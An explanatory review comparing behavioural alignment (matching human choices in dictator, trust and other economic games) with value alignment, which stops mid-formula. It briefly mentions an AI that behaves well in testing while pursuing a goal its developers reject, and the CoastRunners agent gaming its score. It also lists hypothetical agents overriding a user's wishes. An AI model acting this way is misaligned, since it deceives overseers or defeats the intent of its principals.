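# Behavioural alignment: matching AI agents' choices to human choices in economic games, and how this differs from value alignment

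## Alignment, economic games and language-model agents

An AI agent has 10 dollars and may give any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. Economists have put people in this position for decades, in an experiment called the dictator game. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), which pools many such experiments, reports that players gave away 28.3% of the money on average and that 64% gave something. These figures describe what people do, but they are of little help in deciding what the agent should do. That depends on whose money it is, what the owner wanted and what, if anything, the agent owes the stranger.

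Behavioural alignment concerns the first question. An agent is behaviourally aligned with people to the extent that it chooses as they do. The definition in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) also covers what influences the choices and how they change over time. The people must be a specific group, the reference population, whose recorded choices are compared with the agent's.

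Value alignment concerns the second question. An agent is value-aligned when it acts in accordance with the values, intentions or interests it ought to serve, though people have long disagreed about which of these it ought to be. The concern is that a capable system can be very good at pursuing something nobody wanted. Suppose the 10 dollars belong to a client who told the agent to keep them for the rent. If the agent gives 2.83 dollars to a passer-by, it matches the average human choice in the dictator game but misuses the client's money. If the client had asked it to give away the whole sum, the same gift would have been too small.

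People's opinions about proper conduct also differ from what people do. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate each of 11 ways of splitting £10 would be. One group judged a person making the split, and the other judged a language model to which a person had delegated it. Participants could earn a bonus by picking the rating that most others picked, so the answers reflect a shared view more than a private one. The group judging the model gave the same offers lower ratings, although the most common response was the same in both groups. Niszczota and Antoniou describe the social norm in this game as an equal split. An agent that always gave half would follow that norm but would not match how people actually split the money.

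### The games, and how people play them

The dictator game is one of a few experiments that researchers now run on language models. In each, theory makes a definite prediction about how players who care only about their own money will behave, and people depart from it in well-documented ways. When two players' choices interact, the prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A selfish dictator keeps everything because the other player cannot respond.

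Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, analysed the choices of 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the dictator game, they gave an average of 4.3 units out of 10. About half (51%) gave exactly 5, and 9% gave nothing. The average is about 50% higher than Engel's, which is a reason to doubt claims about a single human result.

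In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A selfish responder prefers any positive sum to nothing, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest sum possible. This outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player gains by changing plans alone, so it also allows a proposer to offer 5 dollars to a responder who would refuse anything less. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers.

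A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer 40% out of fairness or out of fear of a refusal. Comparing these offers with those in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, helps separate the two motives. Forsythe and colleagues made that comparison in 1994 with 230 students at the University of Iowa, in an experiment that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) re-creates for language models. Offers were higher in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal explains part of them. Forsythe's team also found that dictators gave more when the money was imaginary than when it was real. This complicates the comparisons that follow, because a language model has no use for money and the re-creation involves no payments, while much of the human data comes from people who played for real money.

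In the trust game, which Berg and colleagues described in 1995, the first player, the trustor, has 10 dollars and chooses how much of it to send to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing. A trustor who expects this sends nothing, and the pair miss out on the 20 extra dollars that sending all 10 would have created.

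*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Kovacs and colleagues report that trustors in that collection sent half their money on average and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. In their own study, participants sent 60% and returned 34%. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, which used a different set-up, reports lower average transfers of 29% and 38% in its two experiments. Individual choices also vary widely. In the six-country data, 40% of trustors sent exactly half, 28% sent everything and 5% sent nothing, so an agent that always sent 6 out of 10 would match the mean but behave like few of the participants.

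In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might earn 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the lone cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would earn more if they both cooperated. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found an average cooperation rate of 47.4%, with a range of 5% to 96.9%.

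Much of that spread comes from the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, reviewed 96 studies and separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between games that people played once, and temptation best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the game's payoffs.

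Choices between lotteries measure a person's appetite for risk. They involve no second player and so have no equilibrium. Kovacs and colleagues used a task with six options, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest paid 8 units either way, the next paid 7 or 10, the third 6 or 12, and so on up to the riskiest, which paid 1 or 19, an average of 10. Someone who cared only about average winnings would never choose the sure 8, but 30% of participants did, and 11% chose the riskiest gamble.

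Economists usually explain the generous choices by social preferences, meaning the weight a player gives to other players' payoffs and to fairness. A player may value the other's gain for its own sake, dislike unequal outcomes, want to increase the total payoff, or want to treat others as they have treated him or her. Niszczota and Antoniou use a slightly different idea, that people feel psychological discomfort when they fall short of a social norm. In the simple model they use, the discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall, and some people feel it more strongly than others.

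Different motives can lead to the same choice, and the games help to tell them apart. A trustor may send money as an investment, expecting to profit, or as something more like a gift. Kovacs and colleagues had data on both motives because their participants also played as dictators and stated how much they expected back. On its own, dictator giving accounted for 12.5% of the variation in what trustors sent, expected returns for 6.6% and risk tolerance for 1.3%. A model that combined all three with a range of personal characteristics left 82% of the variation unexplained. Generosity seems to matter more than calculation here, but we don't know in much detail why people send what they do. Influences on a choice, such as an expected return or a perceived risk, are called behavioural factors. Comparisons between an agent and people that include these factors are limited by this uncertainty about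 what influences people.

### How a language model plays

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word that might come next. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of, which produces a post-trained model, such as the familiar chatbots. Many papers call such a model "aligned". The label refers to this kind of training, so a model can be called aligned even if its choices don't resemble anyone's or serve anyone's interests.

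Base models and post-trained models need different prompts. A base model continues documents, so the experimenter writes the beginning of one. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, wrote records of experiments that stop where a participant's response would come, leaving the model to supply it. With a post-trained model, the experimenter can state the rules and ask for a choice. In one prompt from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), the player has 100 tokens and a randomly chosen partner, who receives two tokens for every token the player gives away. The model must answer with only a number. In a companion prompt, the partner receives half a token for every token given, so the player must give up four times as many tokens to provide the same gain.

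The task can differ slightly between people and models even when the experimenter means to keep it the same. For the prisoner's dilemma in that study, people saw a table of payoffs, while the model got a description in words. This could matter because the models Aher and colleagues used were highly sensitive to wording.

A model normally draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Experimenters therefore ask each question many times in separate conversations. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected 50 valid answers per game from each of several mid-2024 chatbots, which newer models have since replaced. Fifty answers from one model are not much like answers from fifty people, because the chatbots' choices varied far less than human choices across the games. In the prisoner's dilemma,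 for example, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated every time, while 45% of the people in the comparison data did.

There is a second way to read a choice, which dispenses with repeated sampling. If the permitted answers are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the experimenter looks up the probability that the model assigns to each of them after the prompt *s*, and rescales:

*pᵢ* = P(*cᵢ* | *s*) / *Z*, where *Z* = P(*c*₁ | *s*) + P(*c*₂ | *s*) + …

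Suppose a model playing the responder in the ultimatum game gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over words that are neither. The total probability of a valid answer, *Z*, is then 0.8, and the acceptance rate is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Aher and colleagues call *Z* the validity rate. They advise rewording a prompt until *Z* is close to 1 before looking at the choices, so that experimenters aren't tempted to keep whichever wording gives the result they hoped for. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it suits models that answer immediately better than those that write out their reasoning first.

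To get varied choices from a model, experimenters often give it a persona, a description of a person to act out. A persona can be as short as a title and a surname, such as Ms. Olson. Aher and colleagues varied only these, and the outcomes of their simulated ultimatum games still shifted consistently with gender and name.

Post-training that makes a model a more accurate assistant can make it worse at simulating ordinary people. When Aher and colleagues had models simulate people estimating obscure quantities, most of the simulated participants in ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly correct figures, such as 660 degrees Celsius for the melting point of aluminium. Earlier models had not done this, and the three researchers suspect that the cause is the training that makes newer models more truthful.

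### Simulated subjects

Economists took up these experiments largely because a model that answers as people do would be a cheap substitute for human subjects. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023, revised February 2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call this substitute *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. An economist gives *Homo economicus* money, information and preferences, puts it in a situation and deduces what it will do. The economist sets up *Homo silicus* in the same way but runs a simulation to see what it does. Horton and colleagues give two reasons to expect humanlike answers: developers build language models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and their training text includes a vast number of examples of people bargaining, shopping and arguing about prices, along with most published social science.

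Horton and colleagues' first experiment uses a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers put the question to GPT-4, a 2023 model, with six political personas ranging from socialist to libertarian and four new prices between 16 and 100 dollars. They collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. GPT-4 always condemned the original increase when given a left-leaning persona, was more permissive with conservative and libertarian personas, and generally judged steeper increases more harshly. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. The pattern is plausible, but the 1986 study recorded little about its respondents, so there are no human figures to compare with each persona's answers.

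Horton and colleagues also told models which social preferences to have before a set of dictator games. A model told to care only about equity picked the equal outcomes, one told to care about efficiency picked the largest total, and one told to be self-interested kept as much as it could. Without such instructions, some models chose efficiently and others selfishly. By combining these personas, Horton and colleagues built samples of agents that behaved increasingly like human subjects in more complicated games. How closely a model resembles people therefore depends partly on how the experimenter prompts it, and a finding about a model is usually a finding about that model with a particular prompt.

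Horton and colleagues recommend such simulations mainly for piloting experiments. An economist can try out wordings and conditions in minutes, then run the promising ones on people, whose behaviour is still what the research aims to explain. The researchers have an interest in this work, since Horton advises the AI company Anthropic and all three have a financial stake in Expected Parrot, whose site hosts the code for their experiments.

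The most serious doubt is that a model may be recalling published findings rather than simulating people, since the classic experiments and their results are in the training text. Horton and colleagues reran the shovel question in ten other languages, with ten new stories (such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday) and with ten more meant to provoke different answers, and they report that the effects held up. GPT-4 wrote the new stories as well as responding to them, so this is a weaker test than it sounds. Aher and colleagues took the same precaution by writing new material for three of their four experiments, but they left the ultimatum game in its classic form.

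## Behavioural alignment as first defined, and its test in trust games

A language model can stand in for human subjects only if it behaves as they would, and many early simulations assumed that it does. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested this assumption for trust in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They defined trust as a willingness to put one's own interests at risk because one has positive expectations of others, and used "behavioural alignment" to mean the similarity between the models' behaviour and that of humans.

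### The definition

Xie, Chen and colleagues define the behavioural alignment of large language models (LLMs) as "the analogy between LLMs and humans" in both the factors that influence an action (behavioural factors) and the way actions change over time (behavioural dynamics). They assume that behaviour includes the reasoning behind an action as well as the action itself. Because reasoning involves several influences at once and people change what they do over time, comparing single choices would miss a good deal. They say earlier definitions of alignment focus on values, to make models safe and helpful, and don't describe this kind of similarity.

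The factors behind players' choices matter in practice because economists want simulations largely to predict what people would do under new rules. Suppose two players each send 6 dollars in the trust game, one as an investment and the other as a gift. If the experimenter then announces that the trustee can't send anything back, the investor stops sending and the giver continues. A model that matches people's average transfer for the wrong reason will therefore mispredict what they send when the rules change.

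For trust, the team took three factors from earlier research on people: the expectation that the other player will give something back (reciprocity anticipation), sensitivity to the odds (risk perception), and a greater willingness to take a risk on a person than on a lottery (prosocial preference). They varied each factor and checked whether the model's choices changed in the same way as people's had in earlier experiments.

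### Games, personas and human data

The study uses six games. The trust game and a dictator game test for reciprocity, two games with varying odds test for risk, a lottery in two versions tests for prosocial preference, and a repeated trust game shows how behaviour changes over rounds. Xie, Chen and colleagues ran them on GPT-4 and several older OpenAI models, on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and on three sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers built on Llama. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the results describe how models behaved around 2023.

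Each model played as 53 people. GPT-4 wrote the personas, giving each a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and the team prompted the model to forget that it was an AI. Before naming a sum, the model had to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that programmers of software agents have used since the 1990s. The team took the human figures from earlier studies, using different studies for different tests, and recruited no human participants of their own.

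The five published personas are a driven software engineer, a chef who loves giving dinner parties, a compassionate paediatrician, a police officer with a strict code of ethics and a fashion designer who strives for perfection. None of them is mean, poor or suspicious of strangers. If the other 48 are similar, the choice of personas may explain the generous play as much as the model does. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) later built personas from behavioural traits measured in real people, and reports that this brought the agents' choices closer to human ones.

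### Reciprocity

A trustor who hopes to get something back should send more than one who knows that nothing can come back. The human benchmark comes from *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004), which compared the trust game with a dictator game in which the experimenter also tripled the money. A transfer in the dictator game can't be due to trust, as the teaching site EconPort explains, so the difference between the amounts sent in the two games measures how much of the trust-game transfer depends on an expected return.

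People sent an average of 6.0 dollars in the trust game and 3.6 in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot return anything. GPT-4 agents sent 6.9 and 6.3. Xie, Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Both did send less when no return was possible, but people cut their transfers by 2.4 dollars (40%) and GPT-4 agents by only 0.6 (9%). After tripling, the average person's transfer in the dictator game gave the stranger 10.80 dollars and left the sender 6.40, while the average GPT-4 agent's gave the stranger 18.90 and left the sender 3.70.

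The wording of the dictator prompt may have reduced the difference between what GPT-4 sent in the trust game and in the dictator game. The prompt leaves out the sentence about returning money, but it never states that the other player can't return any. A model that failed to infer this would have had little reason to send less.

### A person or a lottery

To measure prosocial preference, Xie, Chen and colleagues offered GPT-4 a choice between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $4.60 on average, so a player who cared only about average winnings would refuse it. In one version a lottery decides the outcome, and in the other it depends on whether another player is trustworthy. In the human study, by Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 29% of people took the risk in the lottery version and 54% in the trust version. GPT-4's figures were 21% and 72%. GPT-4 again differed in the same direction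 as people, taking the risk more often when the outcome depended on another player, but its gap of 51 percentage points was about twice the human gap of 25.

The two versions also differ in what another player stands to gain. In the prompt for the version with a person, the other player gets nothing if the trustor refuses, and 10 or 20 dollars if the trustor accepts. Accepting raises the total payout from 5 dollars to 20 whatever the other player does. An agent that likes giving money to strangers would therefore accept even with no faith in the stranger's honesty. Given how much GPT-4 gave away as a dictator, such generosity explains its 72% at least as well as trust does.

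An earlier draft, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?* (2024), which the team submitted to another conference, has figures for nine models in both tests:

| Player | Sent as dictator | Sent in trust game | Took the gamble | Trusted a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $3.6 | $6.0 | 29% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | $6.3 | $6.9 | 21% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | $3.7 | $4.1 | 68% | 92% |
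| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | $3.5 | $3.5 | 68% | 94% |
| text-davinci-003 | $6.5 | $5.9 | 85% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B | $5.1 | $5.3 | 83% | 98% |
| Llama 2 13B | $5.8 | $5.4 | 94% | 98% |
| Vicuna 33B | $4.1 | $4.2 | 83% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | $6.4 | $6.2 | 91% | 87% |
| Vicuna 7B | $7.4 | $7.4 | 92% | 100% |

Which model is most like people depends on the comparison. Every model except Vicuna 13B trusted the person more often than the lottery, so the direction of the gap between the two rates hardly separates the models. The two GPT-3.5 models, with gaps of 24 and 26 points, come much closer than GPT-4 to the size of the human gap. But GPT-4's rates are clearly the closest to people's, since the GPT-3.5 models took the gamble more than twice as often as people did.

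In the reciprocity columns, several of the other models show almost no difference between the games, and text-davinci-003 differed by as much as GPT-4 but in the wrong direction. The p-value for GPT-4's difference is 0.05, meaning that if the rules had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large in this direction about one time in 20. For text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 13B the p-value is 0.03, although both sent *less* in the trust game. Xie, Chen and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, so they seem to have chosen the direction for each model after seeing its averages. A test for a difference in either direction would give GPT-4 a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant.

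### Risk

The risk test uses a game from Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*. If the trustor declines to trust, both players get 10 dollars. If the trustor trusts and the trustee honours it, both get 15. If the trustee doesn't, the trustor gets 8 and the trustee 22. With a probability *p* that the trustee is trustworthy, trusting pays more on average when

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 10,

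which means when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. In a companion game with the same payoffs, chance decides instead of the trustee.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each participant for the lowest *p* at which they would take the risk. Xie, Chen and colleagues thought language models would struggle with this question, so they asked each persona to say yes or no at ten values of *p*, from 0.1 to 1.0. The share of GPT-4's personas that trusted rose with *p*, and its curve was closer to the human one than any other model's. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and text-davinci-003 also trusted more as *p* rose, while the choices of smaller models such as Vicuna 13B often did not change with *p*.

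Human trust rises with *p* partly because of the method. The team counted a person as trusting at every probability above the minimum he or she had named, so the human curve couldn't fall. A model's curve could, so the general rise in GPT-4's shows that it responded sensibly to the odds. But any calculating player would do the same, including one interested only in money. Evidence that GPT-4 resembles people has to come from where its curve rises and how steeply, and the team compared the curves by eye without reporting the size of the gap.

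Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment is known for finding that participants demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when chance did, apparently because being cheated hurts more than being unlucky. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same reluctance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports a difference of 10 to 20 percent in three of these countries. Xie, Chen and colleagues plotted GPT-4's curves for both games but reported no comparison. Their prompt would have made a comparison hard to interpret anyway, because it includes the question "Would you trust the other player?" even in the game where chance decides.

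This omission matters because the human results conflict. In the lottery experiment, people trusted a person more readily than chance, but *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes Bohnet and Zeckhauser's data as showing less willingness to take risks in a trust game than in a gamble. People may well behave differently when naming the minimum chance they would accept than when accepting or refusing a stated chance. If so, an agent that resembled them would have to show both patterns, each in its own task, and GPT-4 has so far shown one.

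### Repeated games

To study behavioural dynamics, Xie, Chen and colleagues had 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas play the trust game for seven rounds, with a fresh 10 dollars for the trustor each time. They did the same with GPT-3.5. For comparison they took values from the graphs of a 2004 experiment by Cochard and colleagues and looked for patterns in 16 human groups. They found three:

- The trustee usually returns more than the trustor sent.
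- The share returned stays stable except in the last round ("stable" means that it changes by no more than 10% between rounds).
- The sums don't fluctuate often.

GPT-4 showed these patterns in 87.5%, 87.5% and 100% of its 16 games, and GPT-3.5 showed them in 62.5%, 56.25% and 43.75%. In one GPT-4 game, the trustor wrote in its third-round reasoning that the partner always returned half of the tripled money, and it sent 7 dollars. The trustee returned 10.50, and the trustor then sent 8.

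The percentages are hard to interpret because there are none for people. Xie, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human play over several rounds is complex and varied, but they don't report how many of the 16 human groups showed each pattern. If only ten did, GPT-3.5 would be closer to people than GPT-4 on some patterns, and GPT-4 would just be more regular than both. The prompts also never identify the last round, so the agents had no chance to show the change that people make at the end.

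The first pattern isn't automatic. Trustees receive triple what the trustor sends, so they can return more than was sent and still keep some, but in single-round experiments they often don't. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that trustors lost money on average in the original 1995 study and in many replications. Repetition gives trustees a reason to be more generous, since a disappointed trustor can send less next time. Because Xie, Chen and colleagues don't report what GPT-4 trustees return in a single round, we can't tell whether the model responds to this incentive or returns a generous share regardless.

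### What else changed the transfers

Xie, Chen and colleagues also varied the description of the trustee. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual when the prompt described the trustee as female and $0.21 less when it described the trustee as male, and most other models also favoured women. They call this a gender bias and also report racial biases. They don't compare these biases with human data, so the results don't show whether the biases make the models more or less behaviourally aligned. If people in the reference population also send more to women, removing the gender bias would make GPT-4's choices less like theirs.

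Most models sent more to a human trustee than to another language model. In the earlier draft, GPT-4 sent 7.3 dollars to a human and 5.8 to a model. The team then added an instruction about trust to the persona. GPT-4 sent 7.4 dollars when told that it needed to trust the other player. When told that it must not, it still sent 5.8, nearly as much as the roughly 6 dollars that people averaged with no instruction. An agent that sends this much when told not to trust is probably not sending the money out of trust. Like the dictator result, this suggests that most of GPT-4's transfer is a gift.

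The same is partly true of people. According to Ashraf and colleagues, expected returns explained only a fairly small part of what trustors sent in Cox's experiment and another like it. But the pattern is considerably stronger in GPT-4, and the definition was meant to capture exactly this sort of difference in motive.

### What the stated reasons prove

Xie, Chen and colleagues use the personas' written beliefs, desires and intentions to argue that the amounts they give aren't random and that the reasoning behind them resembles human reasoning. In one example, a GPT-4 persona says it strongly believes in the goodness of humanity and gives all 10 dollars. In another, an analyst persona says it knows nothing about the other player and gives 5. One persona writes about putting faith in people when playing the trust game, while one playing the dictator game writes about fairness and kindness.

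The reasons do fit the sums, which is some evidence against random choice, but the team chose the examples and had no matching statements from human participants. A language model also produces each word based on the words before it, so a speech about human goodness makes a large gift more likely to follow. The persona may have determined both the speech and the sum. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), which took its initial inspiration from the trust study, objects to it on similar grounds, noting that other research has found that a model's written reasoning does not reliably explain its actions.

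Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* Guohao Li worked on both this study and the trust study. The team used three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 2 27B. They first asked each model how traits such as age, education or openness to experience affect trust, then had it play the trustor as 50 personas with various combinations of these traits. If a model's answers link openness to greater trust, its open personas should send more money.

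For each trait, they compared the predicted order of the groups with their actual order in play, using a correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation across traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how they asked for the predictions. Explaining the rules of the game before asking didn't help. When asked to predict sums of money, the models also overestimated how much the traits would matter.

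Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. This raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to almost zero in Gemma. In a separate experiment, models forecast their own transfers to a trustee over six rounds. The forecasts mostly got worse the further ahead they went, even though the trustee always returned the same amount.

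These predictions came from separate prompts, whereas GPT-4 in the trust study wrote its reasons and its choice together, so the result doesn't refute the earlier interpretation of GPT-4. Mannekote and colleagues also think that models that reason at length before answering may be more consistent. But a model can evidently state a plausible belief about trust and then make choices that don't match it.

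The paired games are better evidence of what causes a choice. If transfers fall when the trustee can no longer repay, expected repayment was part of the cause, whatever reasons the agent wrote. This evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 shares some behavioural factors with people. It also shows how much each factor affects choices, and those amounts differ between GPT-4 and people.

### How close, to whom and in which tasks

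Xie, Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has "high" behavioural alignment with people in trust games and that models with fewer parameters have less. Their earlier draft claimed high alignment for language-model agents more generally. They don't define "high" in either version. Their tests mainly check whether an effect runs in the same direction as in people, and a model with no resemblance to people would pass such a test about half the time. GPT-4 passed all of them, which is some evidence of alignment, but it would be more accurate to say that its effects run in the same direction as people's and differ considerably in size than to call its alignment "high".

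The definition doesn't specify how closely an agent's choices must match people's, because "analogy" can mean almost any degree of likeness. One researcher might require the same direction of effect, another the same size, and a third the same spread of choices. Llama 2 did poorly on spread, since its transfers clustered much more tightly than people's. The standard should depend on the use. An economist who wants to know whether a rule change raises or lowers trust needs only the right direction, but one who wants to know whether the change is worth its cost also needs the right size.

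Behavioural alignment also depends on which people the agent is meant to resemble. The trust study combines human data from several experiments with different participants. Its benchmark for reciprocity seems to rest on university samples, since Drucker, Horn and colleagues, in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, describe their online replication of Cox's experiment as the first attempt to go beyond such samples. GPT-4's personas, which include a paediatrician and a police officer, are not obviously comparable with these participants. A different benchmark would also change the result. GPT-4's 6.9 dollars is 0.9 dollars above the average in Cox's experiment but 1.9 dollars above the average in Johnson and Mislin's collection.

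Published averages can show whether two groups behave alike overall, but not whether the agents who send a lot in the trust game also give a lot as dictators, which is a natural question about motives. Cox's data can't show this for people either, because different participants played each game, as EconPort's *Triadic Experimental Design* explains. The three factors in the study are also only a selection, so an agent could match people on all of them and still differ in many other ways.

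The study covers only trust, in simplified games. Xie, Chen and colleagues hope that researchers will find behavioural alignment in other kinds of behaviour, and they suggest that their results lay the foundation for simulating whole institutions. Going from these games to institutions would be a large step even if the match were perfect, because their results show how much GPT-4's similarity to people varies between two games that differ by one rule.

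### Other meanings, and later use

The phrase "behavioural alignment" has other meanings. In AI safety, it can mean that a system behaves well, as distinct from having good internal aims. A system might follow every instruction during testing while pursuing a goal that its developers would reject. In research on image recognition, it can mean that a system and people misidentify the same pictures. Two systems that are both right 90% of the time can differ in this respect if one fails on pictures that confuse people and the other fails on pictures that people find easy.

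Researchers also compare styles of play in video games. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) studied *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight over power cells. They trained an AI agent on about 7,900 hours of human play to predict the next controller movement from the images on screen. Individual movements reveal little about style, so the researchers defined situations in which a player has a choice, such as when a healthy enemy is nearby, and recorded how often the player attacked or ran away.

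Sharma and colleagues found that human players varied widely in how readily they fought and how much they explored, and often played in groups. The AI agent was much more uniform and mostly played alone, even though it had learned entirely by imitating people. This work is similar to behavioural alignment as Xie, Chen and colleagues define it, because it compares an agent's behaviour with recorded human choices, but Sharma and colleagues look for patterns of play and don't test for the factors behind them.

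Later work on economic games has kept the term but changed what agents are meant to match. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) applies "behavioral alignment" to ultimatum games, using 2,700 simulations with agents instructed to be greedy, fair or selfless. Some agents also had to reason about what the other player was thinking. The paper measures agents against human norms, whereas the 2024 definition would compare them with what people do. Pairs of fair agents came closest to the norms. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) goes further, abandoning imitation as the aim and proposing to train agents on explicit economic preferences instead.

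*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models do not play the standard games as people do, and that neither newer models nor different prompts have removed the differences. It explains the differences by proposing that a model computes only the baseline that classical theory predicts, while people add a correction, δ, to it. If so, models would be reliable substitutes for people only where δ is small.

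GPT-4's play in the trust study fits this account poorly. If the baseline is the selfish equilibrium, a dictator gives nothing, and people's average gift of 3.6 dollars is the correction. GPT-4 gave 6.3 dollars, which is further from the equilibrium than people were. The personas may explain some of that, but a model that computed only the baseline would have given nothing.

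## How behavioural alignment differs from value alignment

GPT-4's large gifts in the dictator game count against its behavioural alignment because people gave less. Records of what people gave can't be used to judge whether GPT-4's gifts were good choices.

The two kinds of alignment are hard to compare because "value alignment" has no settled meaning. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 research articles and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some researchers mean bringing a system's objective function (the quantity to be maximised) into line with a person's. Others state a broad goal with little indication of how to reach it. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents, which allows for values that conflict or vary with context.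 Their definition is less useful for judging a single choice, which requires knowing what the agent should have been aligned with.

### Six possible aims

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six answers to the question of what an AI agent should be aligned with. Suppose a man gives an agent access to his bank account and tells it to cut his spending as much as possible.

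- *Instructions*: the agent does what he tells it to do. It cancels the heating in January.
- *Expressed intentions*: the agent does what he means. It keeps the heating on and looks for a cheaper supplier.
- *Revealed preferences*: the agent does what his behaviour shows he prefers. He spends 200 dollars a month on a betting site, so it leaves that money alone.
- *Informed preferences*: the agent does what he would want if he were rational and informed. If he would give up betting once he understood the odds, it blocks the payments.
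- *Interests*: the agent does what is objectively best for him. It blocks the payments even if he understands the odds and still wants to bet.
- *Values*: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines it. It won't save him money by leaving his flatmate to pay all the rent.

Gabriel prefers to align AI with values rather than with instructions, intentions, preferences or interests. Instructions taken literally go wrong, as they did for King Midas. An agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person's intentions can be mistaken or cruel. So can informed preferences, since someone can know all the facts, reason well and still want to hurt people. Interests are harder to fault, because most people agree on the core of what makes a life go well, but stealing may be in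 someone's interest without being permissible. Moral principles can combine the other aims. For example, an agent might follow its user's directions unless doing so would harm someone else.

Gabriel accepts that this leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to use in practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about choices they based on their values and study what role those values played.

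*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, reduces the list to instructions, intentions, preferences and values. It describes value alignment, which requires a system to tell right from wrong, as the most advanced of the four. The levels can conflict, although ranking them suggests that a system progresses from one to the next. For example, an agent that refuses to leave the flatmate with the rent may be going against its user's instructions, intentions and preferences.

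### A formula for value alignment

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) define value alignment in a way that a computer can evaluate. They represent a value as preferences between states of the world, and judge a norm by whether it leads to the preferred states. A norm here is an imposed rule, such as a ban or a tax, and differs from a social norm, which is what people judge appropriate.

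For a value *v*, let Prf(*s*, *s*′) be a number from −1 to 1 that says how much an agent holding that value prefers state *s*′ to state *s*. A norm *n* rules out some actions and leaves a set of paths that events can still follow, each made up of steps from one state to the next. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference per step:

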